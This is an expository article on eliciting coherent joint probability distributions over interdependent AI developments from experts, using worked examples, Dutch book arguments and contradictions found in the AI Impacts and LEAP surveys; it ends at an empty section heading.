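# Eliciting joint probability distributions over interdependent AI developments from experts

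## What do separate forecasts of AI developments leave out?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence usually cover one development at a time, such as the year by which AI systems will match people at some task, or the probability that AI will cause a disaster before some date. Separate forecasts leave out how these developments affect one another. Faster progress might make a disaster more likely, and a disaster might lead to laws that slow progress. A joint probability distribution captures these links by assigning a probability to every combination of outcomes of several uncertain quantities. There is little historical data for estimating such a distribution for AI. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, consider asking experts the only sensible option when relevant data are missing. Elicitation means asking them through a structured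 procedure that expresses their uncertainty as numbers.

Suppose an expert forecasts both rapid AI progress by 2030 (R) and a large AI-caused harm by 2035 (H). She gives R a probability of 0.25 and H a probability of 0.05. These are marginal probabilities, meaning that each concerns one event regardless of whether the other occurs. She then gives two conditional probabilities, which concern one event assuming that the other does or does not occur. She thinks the harm has a probability of 0.30 if rapid progress occurs, written P(H|R) = 0.30, and 0.02 if it does not, written P(H|not R) = 0.02.

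Each answer looks reasonable, but they cannot all stand. The harm happens either with rapid progress or without it, so its probability is the sum over the two routes, a rule that textbooks call the law of total probability:

P(H) = P(R) × P(H|R) + P(not R) × P(H|not R) = 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.075 + 0.015 = 0.09.

She said 0.05. Her conditional answers make the harm nearly twice as likely as her direct answer does.

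### What two marginals leave open

Suppose that a survey had asked her only for the marginals, 0.25 and 0.05. How likely would she then think it that both events happen? If R and H were independent, meaning that news of one would not change her probability for the other, the answer would be the product, 0.0125. But nothing in the two marginals says that they are independent. The joint probability cannot exceed the probability of the rarer event, and it cannot fall so low that the remaining combinations add up to more than 1. In general,

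max(0, P(R) + P(H) − 1) ≤ P(R and H) ≤ min(P(R), P(H)).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2018) shows that they also apply to conditional events. Here they put P(H and R) between 0 and 0.05. Dividing the upper bound by P(R) shows that P(H|R) can be at most 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. The expert's 0.30 therefore contradicts her marginals, whatever her fourth answer is.

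| | Least overlap | Independence | Greatest overlap | Her conditionals, with P(R) = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and H | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| R without H | 0.25 | 0.2375 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| H without R | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.7125 | 0.75 | 0.735 |
| P(H) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| P(H\|R) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Each column is a full joint distribution, and the first three share the same two marginals. In the first, harm comes only if progress is not rapid, perhaps because rapid progress also brings better defences, while in the third it comes only if progress is rapid. A forecaster who publishes only the marginals, 0.25 and 0.05, could hold either view or anything between.

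The fourth column shows why her answers clash and suggests a general test. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (2013) treats the probability of each combination as an unknown and each statement by an expert as an equation or inequality in those unknowns. Any solution is a joint distribution that fits what the expert said. Her two marginals alone have infinitely many solutions. Adding one conditional within the allowed range, such as P(H|R) = 0.10, leaves exactly one. A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one joint distribution fits it. None fits her four actual answers, so they are incoherent.

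### Why incoherent odds guarantee a loss

The classic argument for coherence is based on betting. If an expert thinks an event has probability 0.05, she should regard $5 as a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the event happens, whether she is buying or selling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey. Bruno de Finetti introduced the term "incoherent" for degrees of belief that expose their holder to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The entry's simplest case is a person who gives probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its denial. She pays $1.02 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay her $1.

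Conditional probabilities also require a bet that is called off if the condition does not occur. In Gilio and Sanfilippo's account, a person who says P(H|R) = 0.30 will pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if both H and R occur, nothing if R occurs without H, and her $30 if R does not occur. With such bets, a bookmaker can use the expert's own prices to make her lose money whatever happens. Her gains and losses in dollars are as follows.

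| Her bet | R and H | R without H | H without R | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a $100 bet on H for $5 | −95 | +5 | −95 | +5 |
| Buys a $100 bet on H for $30, off unless R | +70 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys a $100 bet on H for $2, off if R | 0 | 0 | +98 | −2 |
| Buys a $28 bet on R for $7 | +21 | +21 | −7 | −7 |
| Total | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

She loses $4 whatever happens. Through the last three bets she in effect buys a $100 bet on H for $9, and in the first she sells the same bet for $5. The loss comes from the gap between the 9% that her conditional probabilities imply and the 5% that she stated. Lehman and Kemeny separately proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets at coherent prices can guarantee a loss.

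Real traders do profit from incoherent odds. On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event occurs, so the prices of all the possible outcomes of one question should add up to $1, but often they don't. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made about $40 million from such gaps between April 2024 and April 2025. Nearly all of it came from inconsistent prices within one question. Traders made only about $95,000 across the pairs of logically linked questions in the study, all of which were about the 2024 US election. That small sum doesn't show that prices on separate questions are consistent, since few people were trading when the gaps opened and there was little to win.

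The total depends heavily on what is counted. Using a different sample and stricter rules for matching trades, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, put the profit from two channels at $1.12 million. All but $32,000 of this came through a tool that lets traders convert certain holdings into cash and other shares before the question resolves. Without such a tool, a trader who spots incoherent prices may have to tie up money until the outcome is known, and many of the inconsistencies remain.

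Philosophers have objected to the Dutch book argument that an expert who fills in a survey places no bets. She could refuse every wager, and a kind bookmaker could reverse all four bets and hand her a sure $4, so the threat of losing money is a poor reason to call her irrational. Her answers are still a problem for an analyst who needs a single distribution, because none matches all four numbers and the analyst must change something. The analyst can't tell from the contradiction alone which answer is wrong. She may have underrated the harm when she thought about it in general, or overrated it once the question made her picture rapid progress. Methods of coherence repair look for the closest set of numbers that does fit together. But coherence doesn't make a forecast accurate. Someone who gave 0.99 to both events and to each conditional would be coherent even if both events were unlikely.

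### Decisions that turn on the overlap

Some decisions require only the marginal probabilities. If rapid progress and a large harm each require separate spending, and neither makes the other more expensive to handle, the expected total cost is the same in the first three columns of the first table. The probability of both events matters when they would do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone, or when they draw on the same reserve.

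Suppose a government could train a reserve of technical staff for $1 billion. The reserve would save $50 billion if a large harm (H) struck during rapid progress (R), when all other skilled people were busy, and would save nothing otherwise. It is worth funding if P(R and H) is above 0.02. If R and H are independent, the expected saving is $625 million, which is less than the reserve costs. If they overlap as much as possible, the expected saving is $2.5 billion. The expert's marginal probabilities are consistent with both figures, so an official who multiplies 0.25 by 0.05 rejects the reserve only because they have assumed independence.

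*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives a simple example of the same problem. An object drawn from a container is black with probability 0.7 and spherical with probability 0.6, and a player must guess both colour and shape. A correct guess of "white sphere" wins 540 and a wrong one loses 50, while "black sphere" has smaller stakes. The probability of a white sphere could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, so even exact marginal probabilities don't determine the best guess. Given the payoffs, "white sphere" is best if its probability is above about 0.09, and "black sphere" is best below that.

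Insurers already have to consider whether AI-related losses will occur together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of such a loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 25. If all the companies rely on one model and would fail together, it can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. Each company's risk and the average number of claims are the same in both cases, but modest reserves are enough only if the losses are independent. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more linked claims.

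The think tank CSIS (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, likewise warned that one model's failure could cause thousands of correlated losses among unrelated policyholders, which would prevent insurers from pooling risk as usual. It cited a report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. CSIS attributes these exclusions partly to correlation, but more to insurers' inability to see which models their clients run or how clients control them. Spreading clients over several AI companies may not help much. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reported a warning, in research from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, that losses can spread even where providers differ.

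### How many numbers a full answer needs

Asking experts for the whole joint distribution would capture the overlap, and with two events this is easy. The probabilities of the four combinations must add up to 1, so three numbers determine them all: the two marginals and a measure of dependence. Lin (2026) uses the odds ratio as that measure in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation*. In the running example, the odds of harm are 0.30 to 0.70 with rapid progress and 0.02 to 0.98 without it, so the odds ratio is 21. If the events were independent, it would be 1.

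The number of probabilities an expert must give roughly doubles with each added event. For n yes-or-no events there are 2^n combinations of outcomes, so a joint distribution has 2^n − 1 free numbers. Three events need 7 and ten need 1,023, which would take an expert about 17 hours at one minute per answer. Only 10 of the 1,023 are marginals. Another 45 describe pairs of events, and the remaining 968 describe how three or more events are related. Lin proves that, as long as every combination has some chance of occurring, any set of marginals can be combined with any dependence structure of this kind to give exactly one joint distribution.

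Asking experts only about pairs of developments can miss a dependence completely. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three events: the first lands heads, the second lands heads, and both land the same way up. Any two of these events are independent, yet knowing whether any two occurred determines whether the third did. Whether AI developments often behave like this is an open question, but a harm might require a capable model, weak security and a motivated attacker all at once, with any two mattering little without the third. Practical methods need far fewer answers than the 1,023 required for a full joint distribution over ten yes-or-no developments, because they assume that most of the possible links are absent or take a simple form.

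### Belief, agreement between experts, and causation

Dependence in this sense is what Werner and colleagues call "a property of an expert's belief". They note that another expert with different knowledge may not share it. People easily mistake two other things for it.

Correlation across experts' separate forecasts doesn't show whether any one expert thinks two events are related. Suppose that Anna gives rapid progress (R) a probability of 0.10 and a harm (H) a probability of 0.02, while Ben gives them 0.40 and 0.08. Ben considers both events more likely than Anna does, and a chart of many such answers would slope upwards, yet Anna and Ben might each regard the events as independent. Conversely, if every expert on a panel answers 0.25 and 0.05, there is no variation to correlate, even if all of them believe that the harm can come only through rapid progress.

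If a reader trusts Anna and Ben equally and averages their joint distributions, the marginals are again 0.25 and 0.05, but the joint probability is 0.017 instead of the 0.0125 implied by independence. The events are dependent for this reader because rapid progress would be a sign that Ben was right, and Ben also thought harm more likely. This dependence comes from the reader's uncertainty about whom to believe and provides no information about any mechanism that either expert has in mind.

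The other is causation. The expert in the running example thinks harm is far more likely if progress is rapid, but she has not said that progress would cause it. She may expect governments to drop their safety rules, which would both speed up progress and leave people exposed. Conditional probabilities can also be calculated for an earlier event given a later one. Her conditionals, together with P(R) = 0.25, imply that P(R|H) is 0.075/0.09, or about 0.83, though a harm in 2034 could not have caused rapid progress by 2030. Werner and colleagues leave most of the research on causal judgement out of their review. An insurer can set reserves without causal judgements, because reserves depend only on how often losses occur together. A government that wants to prevent the harm by slowing progress also needs to know whether progress would cause it. If weak safety rules cause both, limits on computing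 power might delay R without reducing the danger.

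## Where do the answers in AI surveys contradict one another?

The expert in the running example contradicted herself within four answers. The best-known contradiction in surveys of AI researchers is between the answers of two large groups, so it is harder to tell whether anyone is wrong and, if so, who.

One contradiction appears in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports on the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. Some forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and as a group gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and as a group gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

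### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The question about tasks concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerns "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

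The two dates are hard to reconcile because an occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one complex task. Once machines can do every task, it is hard to name an occupation they could not do, so full automation should be at least as probable as HLMI by any given year. But in the survey answers, HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047, while full automation has a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Linear interpolation gives full automation about a 15% chance by 2047. No joint distribution over the two dates can match these probabilities if machines that can do every task can also do every job.

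The gap has appeared in all three rounds with published results. The dates below come from an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). For the 2016 round, the journal version has 2136 instead of 2138.

| Round | Every task: 10% and 50% dates | Every occupation: 10% and 50% dates | Gap at 50% | Answers (tasks, occupations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025, 2061 | 2036, 2138 | 77 years | 259, 97 |
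| 2022 | 2029, 2060 | 2050, 2164 | 104 years | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2027, 2047 | 2037, 2116 | 69 years | 1,714, 774 |

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". A researcher who fears a war or an economic collapse could reasonably give a later date on the question without that assumption. Disruption would have to be very likely to explain the whole gap, though. If HLMI brings full automation with it, the probability of full automation by 2047 is at least 0.50 times the probability that no disruption occurs. To keep that product at or below 15%, researchers would have to put the probability of a major disruption of science at 70% or more. If the straight line is too low and the true figure for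 2047 is 20%, they would still have to put it at 60% or more.

In the questions about occupations, respondents also first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named and dated an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give a later date in their final answer. Grace and colleagues also suspect, from testing the questions on people beforehand, that some respondents thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or gave a date for adoption despite the instructions.

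Small changes in a definition can create or remove a contradiction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but it describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues deliberately replaced it with a more demanding one in the 2016 round, as they explain in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Under the older definition, the gap would not be a contradiction, since machines could master most professions decades before the last one.

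### Different people answered the two questions

AI Impacts' page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that some participants answered the question about tasks and others the question about occupations. The contradiction between the two sets of answers therefore doesn't show that any one person was inconsistent. The 1,714 people asked about tasks may all expect full automation of occupations just as soon as machines can do every task, and the 774 asked about occupations may all think that machines will need until the next century to master every task.

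But the survey assigned these questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views on average. A 69-year gap is too large to be due to chance, especially when it has appeared three times. Averaging didn't create the gap either. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. If every researcher, asked either question on its own, would have made full automation at least as probable as HLMI by any given year, the average curves would show the same order. They show the reverse, so some of these researchers would almost certainly have given contradictory answers if asked each question separately. Nobody knows which ones, or whether they would have stood by both answers after seeing them side by side.

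The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls. About half of the respondents to the occupation questions gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 2116 date was 93 years away, so it depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. The 10% dates need much less extrapolation and are still ten years apart.

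Another result suggests that the question about occupations is the outlier. Researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating each person's rate of progress gave a median of 19 years until their area reached that level, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is weak support, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

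### The same forecast in years and in probabilities

Some wording effects in the survey occur even when the event is defined identically. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, so a researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years should also say that the chance will reach 50% in 20 years. Yet the 50% date was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. The 2016 survey found a similar effect in all its prediction questions. Forecasting research doesn't clearly show which format is more accurate, so each round has averaged the two.

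If an expert gives a date for rapid progress but a probability that a large harm will occur by 2035, her two answers may contradict each other only because their formats differ. An analyst who combines them into a joint distribution could miss this.

Some people in the survey contradicted themselves. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance within 10 years and a 30% chance within 20 contradicts herself, since whatever happens within 10 years also happens within 20. In the 2023 round, 196 people, about 7% of the total, gave probabilities that fell over time. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as errors and deleted them. A few of these people may have misread the question, since seven gave answers that added up to exactly 100%, as though they were splitting the event's probability among the periods.

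These dates are several years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions a fourth round in 2024, but in late 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

### A median date that depends on a condition

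More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its white paper, describes monthly surveys of experts and the public. The panel is broader than the AI Impacts sample. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* report (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The other respondents were 58 superforecasters, generalists who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public. Many of the questions concern the near future, so researchers can later check the panelists' accuracy.

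Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

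The median expert gave an 80% probability to AGI before 2100. Conditional on its arrival, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A single forecaster who held all these views could multiply each conditional probability by 0.80 to get the unconditional one.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance by then, with no supposition |
|---|---|---|
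| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

She thinks AGI probably won't exist by 2050, giving it a 40% chance by then and a 60% chance by 2065. By linear interpolation, her unconditional median is around 2057. The heading above these results gives a median forecast of AGI "by 2050", about seven years earlier, because it omits the condition that AGI arrives. This error is larger for people who have more doubt that AGI will arrive. Someone who gives AGI a 45% chance before 2100 has no unconditional median this century, even if her median conditional on its arrival is also 2050.

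These calculations hold for one person, but the published figures are medians across many people. The expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other. Here is an invented panel of three experts whose medians match LEAP's.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
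| Expert C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

All three experts are coherent, but their median chance of AGI by 2050 is 25%, well below the 40% obtained by multiplying the other two medians. If the same conditional answers had been distributed differently, with A giving 90%, B 20% and C 50%, the median chance of AGI by 2050 would have been 48%. The 40% is therefore the forecast of an imaginary expert who gave both median answers, and may not be the panel's median view. To find the panel's median, the analyst has to multiply each person's own answers before taking the median. A published unconditional median of 30%, for example, would not by itself show that any expert had been incoherent.

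Comparing LEAP with the AI Impacts survey produces another apparent contradiction. LEAP's AGI is easier to reach than HLMI in most respects, since it leaves out physical work, allows failure on some tasks and can cost more than a person. It should therefore arrive earlier, yet LEAP's experts, who answered more than two years after the AI Impacts respondents, gave a later date. Several differences between the surveys contribute to this. The respondents come from different professions. LEAP's date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, while the AI Impacts date assumes that science continues undisrupted. LEAP also requires a commercial product and the agreement of most of the panel. Finally, LEAP reports the median of individual answers, while AI Impacts averages whole curves. With so many differences, the two dates are almost no evidence of whether the experts' beliefs conflict.

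### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, described three scenarios for the end of 2030. A later survey of economists reused them. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures. The institute first announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

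The experts had forecast vote shares, not those probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the progress made by then. An expected vote share is different from a probability of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

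If an expert's answer of 23% is the share of the panel she expects, on average, to choose "rapid", it is compatible with any probability of a majority for "rapid" from zero to nearly 46%. She might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway, in which case the probability of a majority is zero. Or she might see a 46% chance that slightly more than half will choose "rapid" and otherwise expect nobody to, which also averages out at about 23%. The expected share equals the probability of a majority if the panel is sure to be unanimous, whichever way it goes. But in that case a respondent who reports the single most likely share, instead of the average, will answer 0% or 100%, however unsure she is.

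One of the report's authors defended the design in the discussion below that post, arguing that nobody can objectively settle whether progress has been "rapid", so a later panel vote gives the institute an outcome against which to score and reward forecasts. That is a good reason to ask about a vote, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities. A commentator known as titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). By early December 2025 the institute had changed both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in wave 8 also uses a vote but avoids the error by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

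The critic also objected that even the slow scenario described great progress, and that offering nothing slower could bias answers towards faster progress. The institute's author replied that the "best matching" wording lets the slow scenario cover anything slower, and that some respondents believed AI had already reached that scenario. If panelists disagree that much about the present, they can give different answers without disagreeing about the future. To measure any bias from the scenarios, the survey would have had to give a random part of the panel a version of the question with a slower option.

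### Extinction at one in twenty or one in 15 million

Estimates of extreme risks are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In an experiment reported in 2023 by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The respondents were college graduates, according to Grace and colleagues, who cite the experiment as an extreme example of how framing can affect forecasts of risk from AI.

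That experiment changed both the format and the examples, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference. Asking for a percentage may lead people to think in whole numbers, while an example as rare as death by lightning may suggest that a tiny answer is appropriate. In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents' 5% reflects belief in a minuscule chance. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and those who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher ones. The *FAQ* adds that the effect had appeared only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. These points are fair, but they don't show that 5% is right.

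The AI Impacts survey also contains a smaller contradiction. It asked some researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It asked others for the probability that this will happen through human inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it can't be more probable. Yet Grace and colleagues report a median of 10% for loss of control and 5% for the broader question, with means of 19.4% and 16.2%. The difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 round had the same pattern. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. Each researcher saw only one of these wordings, so this contradiction too is between groups.

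Nearly all of them did, however, answer another question, which asked them to suppose that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst category was 9%, whereas the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% when the question did not assume HLMI. A person could consistently hold both views only if she thought AI more dangerous if it never reaches HLMI, or did not count permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. AI Impacts stresses that the median was 5% on both questions and takes this as a sign of robustness, but the difference in means suggests that a sizeable minority gave inconsistent answers.

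### Which data would tell the causes apart

AI Impacts has published its anonymised responses, so analysts can check some individual respondents' answers for contradictions. They can count how many respondents gave extinction a higher probability than "extremely bad" outcomes, and measure the difference. Among those who answered about occupations, they can also look for anyone who predicted full automation at an earlier date than the automation of an occupation they had named as one of the last to be automated. They can't check the 69-year gap this way, because the survey did not ask anyone both of the questions involved.

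To test whether wording causes the gap, researchers could give some people one question, some the other, and some both in random order. This would be better than asking everyone both questions, because a respondent who has just written 2047 may adjust her next answer to match, which would hide the effect of the wording. If there is a large gap between the single-question groups but none among people who see both questions, that would suggest the wording is responsible. If the gap persists among people who see both, researchers would still need to ask them whether they accept that HLMI implies full automation.

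The simplest way to find out whether an expert's forecasts contradict each other is to ask how likely it is that machines could do every occupation by 2047 (full automation) if they could do every task better and more cheaply by then (HLMI). Suppose she gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation 15%. Those forecasts allow an answer of at most 0.15/0.50, or 30%, so an answer of 100% would be incoherent. If she says 30% or less, her numbers are consistent, and the disagreement is about what "task" and "occupation" cover.

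## How should an expert be asked about the link between two developments?

A question such as "If machines can do every task by 2047, how likely is it that they can do every occupation?" asks for a conditional probability. This was the most common format in the case studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed, but there are at least six alternatives. People find some easier than others, some produce more contradictory answers, and one makes little sense for something that will happen only once.

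Whatever the format, the marginal probabilities have to come before any question about the link. Otherwise each expert relies on their own assumptions about how likely each development is, and nobody can compare or combine the answers, as Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018) point out in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*.

### Asking about yes-or-no events

The expert in the running example gave rapid progress by 2030 (R) a probability of 0.25 and a large harm by 2035 (H) a probability of 0.05. The conditional question is "Suppose rapid progress occurs by 2030. What is the probability of a large harm by 2035?" Her earlier answer of 0.30 exceeded 0.20, the maximum consistent with her marginals, so suppose she now says 0.10.

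The joint question is "What is the probability that both occur?" The matching answer is 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.025. Whatever the expert believes about the link, her answer must lie between 0 and 0.05, so an error of one percentage point changes the implied dependence a great deal.

A verbal scale spares her the numbers. Swain and Guttmann introduced one in 1983 for judging whether one human error makes another more likely, as part of their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Applied to AI, the question would be "How strongly does a large harm depend on rapid progress: not at all, or to a low, medium, high or complete degree?" The analyst then calculates

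P(H|R) = (1 + K × P(H)) / (K + 1),

where K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium, 1 for high and 0 for complete. With P(H) at 0.05, "low" becomes about 0.10, "medium" 0.19 and "high" 0.525. "High" would be incoherent here, and nothing in the wording would warn her.

### Asking about quantities

Many AI developments are quantities, such as the AI industry's worldwide revenue in 2030 (Y) and worldwide losses from AI-enabled crime in 2032 (X). Suppose an expert's medians are $1 trillion for Y and $200 billion for X, meaning she thinks each quantity is as likely to land above its median as below it. The table gives six ways to ask her how the two are related. The last column shows how someone who believes in a fairly strong link, with a correlation of 0.59, would answer.

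| Format | Question | Answer if independent | Answer if correlation is 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional exceedance | If revenue is above your median, how likely are losses to be above your median? | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Joint probability | How likely are both to be above your medians? | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Quadrant probability | How likely are both to be on the same side of your medians? | 0.50 | 0.70 |
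| Conditional quantile | If revenue is at your 90th percentile, at which percentile do you expect losses to be? | 50th | 72nd |
| Direct correlation | What is the rank correlation between revenue and losses? | 0 | 0.57 |
| Verbal scale | How strong is the relationship, from 1 (very strong negative) to 7 (very strong positive)? | 4 | 6 |

Simple arithmetic links the first three answers. Half of the expert's probability lies above each median, so the chance that both quantities are above must equal the chance that both are below. It follows that

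P(X above median | Y above median) = 2 × P(both above) = P(both on the same side).

An expert who answers 0.70 to the first question and 0.55 to the third has contradicted herself, whatever the rest of her joint distribution is. The conditional and quadrant questions also make contradictions less likely, because any single answer from 0 to 1 is coherent.

The conditional quantile leads to Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which measures how closely the ranking of one quantity follows the ranking of the other. The formula is

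expected percentile of X = 0.5 + ρ × (percentile of Y − 0.5).

Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, give the example of a man whose height is at the 70th percentile. If an expert expects his weight to be at the 60th, ρ is the ratio of the two distances from the median, 0.10/0.20, or 0.50. The 72nd percentile in the table gives 0.55 instead of 0.57 because this formula is linear, while the relationship in the joint distribution behind the table is slightly curved. The seven-point verbal scale is much coarser. An answer S converts to ρ = (S − 4)/3, so an expert can choose 0.33 (S = 5) or 0.67 (S = 6) but no value between them.

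The remaining format, the concordance probability, needs a population to draw from. Clemen and Reilly pick two men at random and ask how likely the lighter one is to be the shorter one too. For AI, an analyst could pick two companies and ask, "Company A gives more of its work to AI agents than company B does. How likely is it that A also loses more money to AI failures?" An answer of 0.50 means no link. The formula τ = 2P − 1 converts the answer P to Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, so 0.70 gives a tau of 0.40.

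### Turning an answer of 0.70 into a correlation

Risk models often need a correlation, even if the expert gave a probability. To convert one into the other, the analyst has to assume a copula, a function that joins separate marginal distributions into a joint one. A common choice is the normal copula. It gives two quantities the same kind of dependence as a bell-shaped joint distribution, while each keeps whatever marginal the expert gave it. If r is the correlation of that bell-shaped distribution, then

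P(X above median | Y above median) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If the expert answers 0.70, arcsin(r) is 0.20π, or 36 degrees, so r is the sine of 36 degrees, about 0.59. An answer of 0.60 gives an r of about 0.31, and 0.80 gives about 0.81.

This conversion assumes that the stated medians are the expert's real ones. Suppose she sees no link between the two developments, but on reflection gives losses a 60% chance of exceeding $200 billion, her stated median. She will answer 0.60, and the formula will give a correlation of 0.31 solely because the median was misplaced.

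It also assumes that one number describes the link at every level. Under a normal copula with r at 0.59, if revenue exceeds its 95th percentile, losses have about a 30% chance of exceeding theirs. Other copulas fit the same answer of 0.70 at the medians but give different probabilities at the extremes. The chance is about 51% with the Gumbel copula, which ties quantities together most tightly when both are high, and about 11% with the Clayton copula, which does so when both are low. An answer about medians therefore doesn't determine how often very high revenue and very high losses would coincide, which is what an insurer most needs to know.

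The analyst can ask about the extremes directly. In a Dutch rainfall study that Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles describe, experts considered all the samples in which rain lasted more than four hours (the 95th percentile for duration). They estimated the percentage of these in which more than six millimetres fell (the 95th percentile for amount).

### Which questions people answer best

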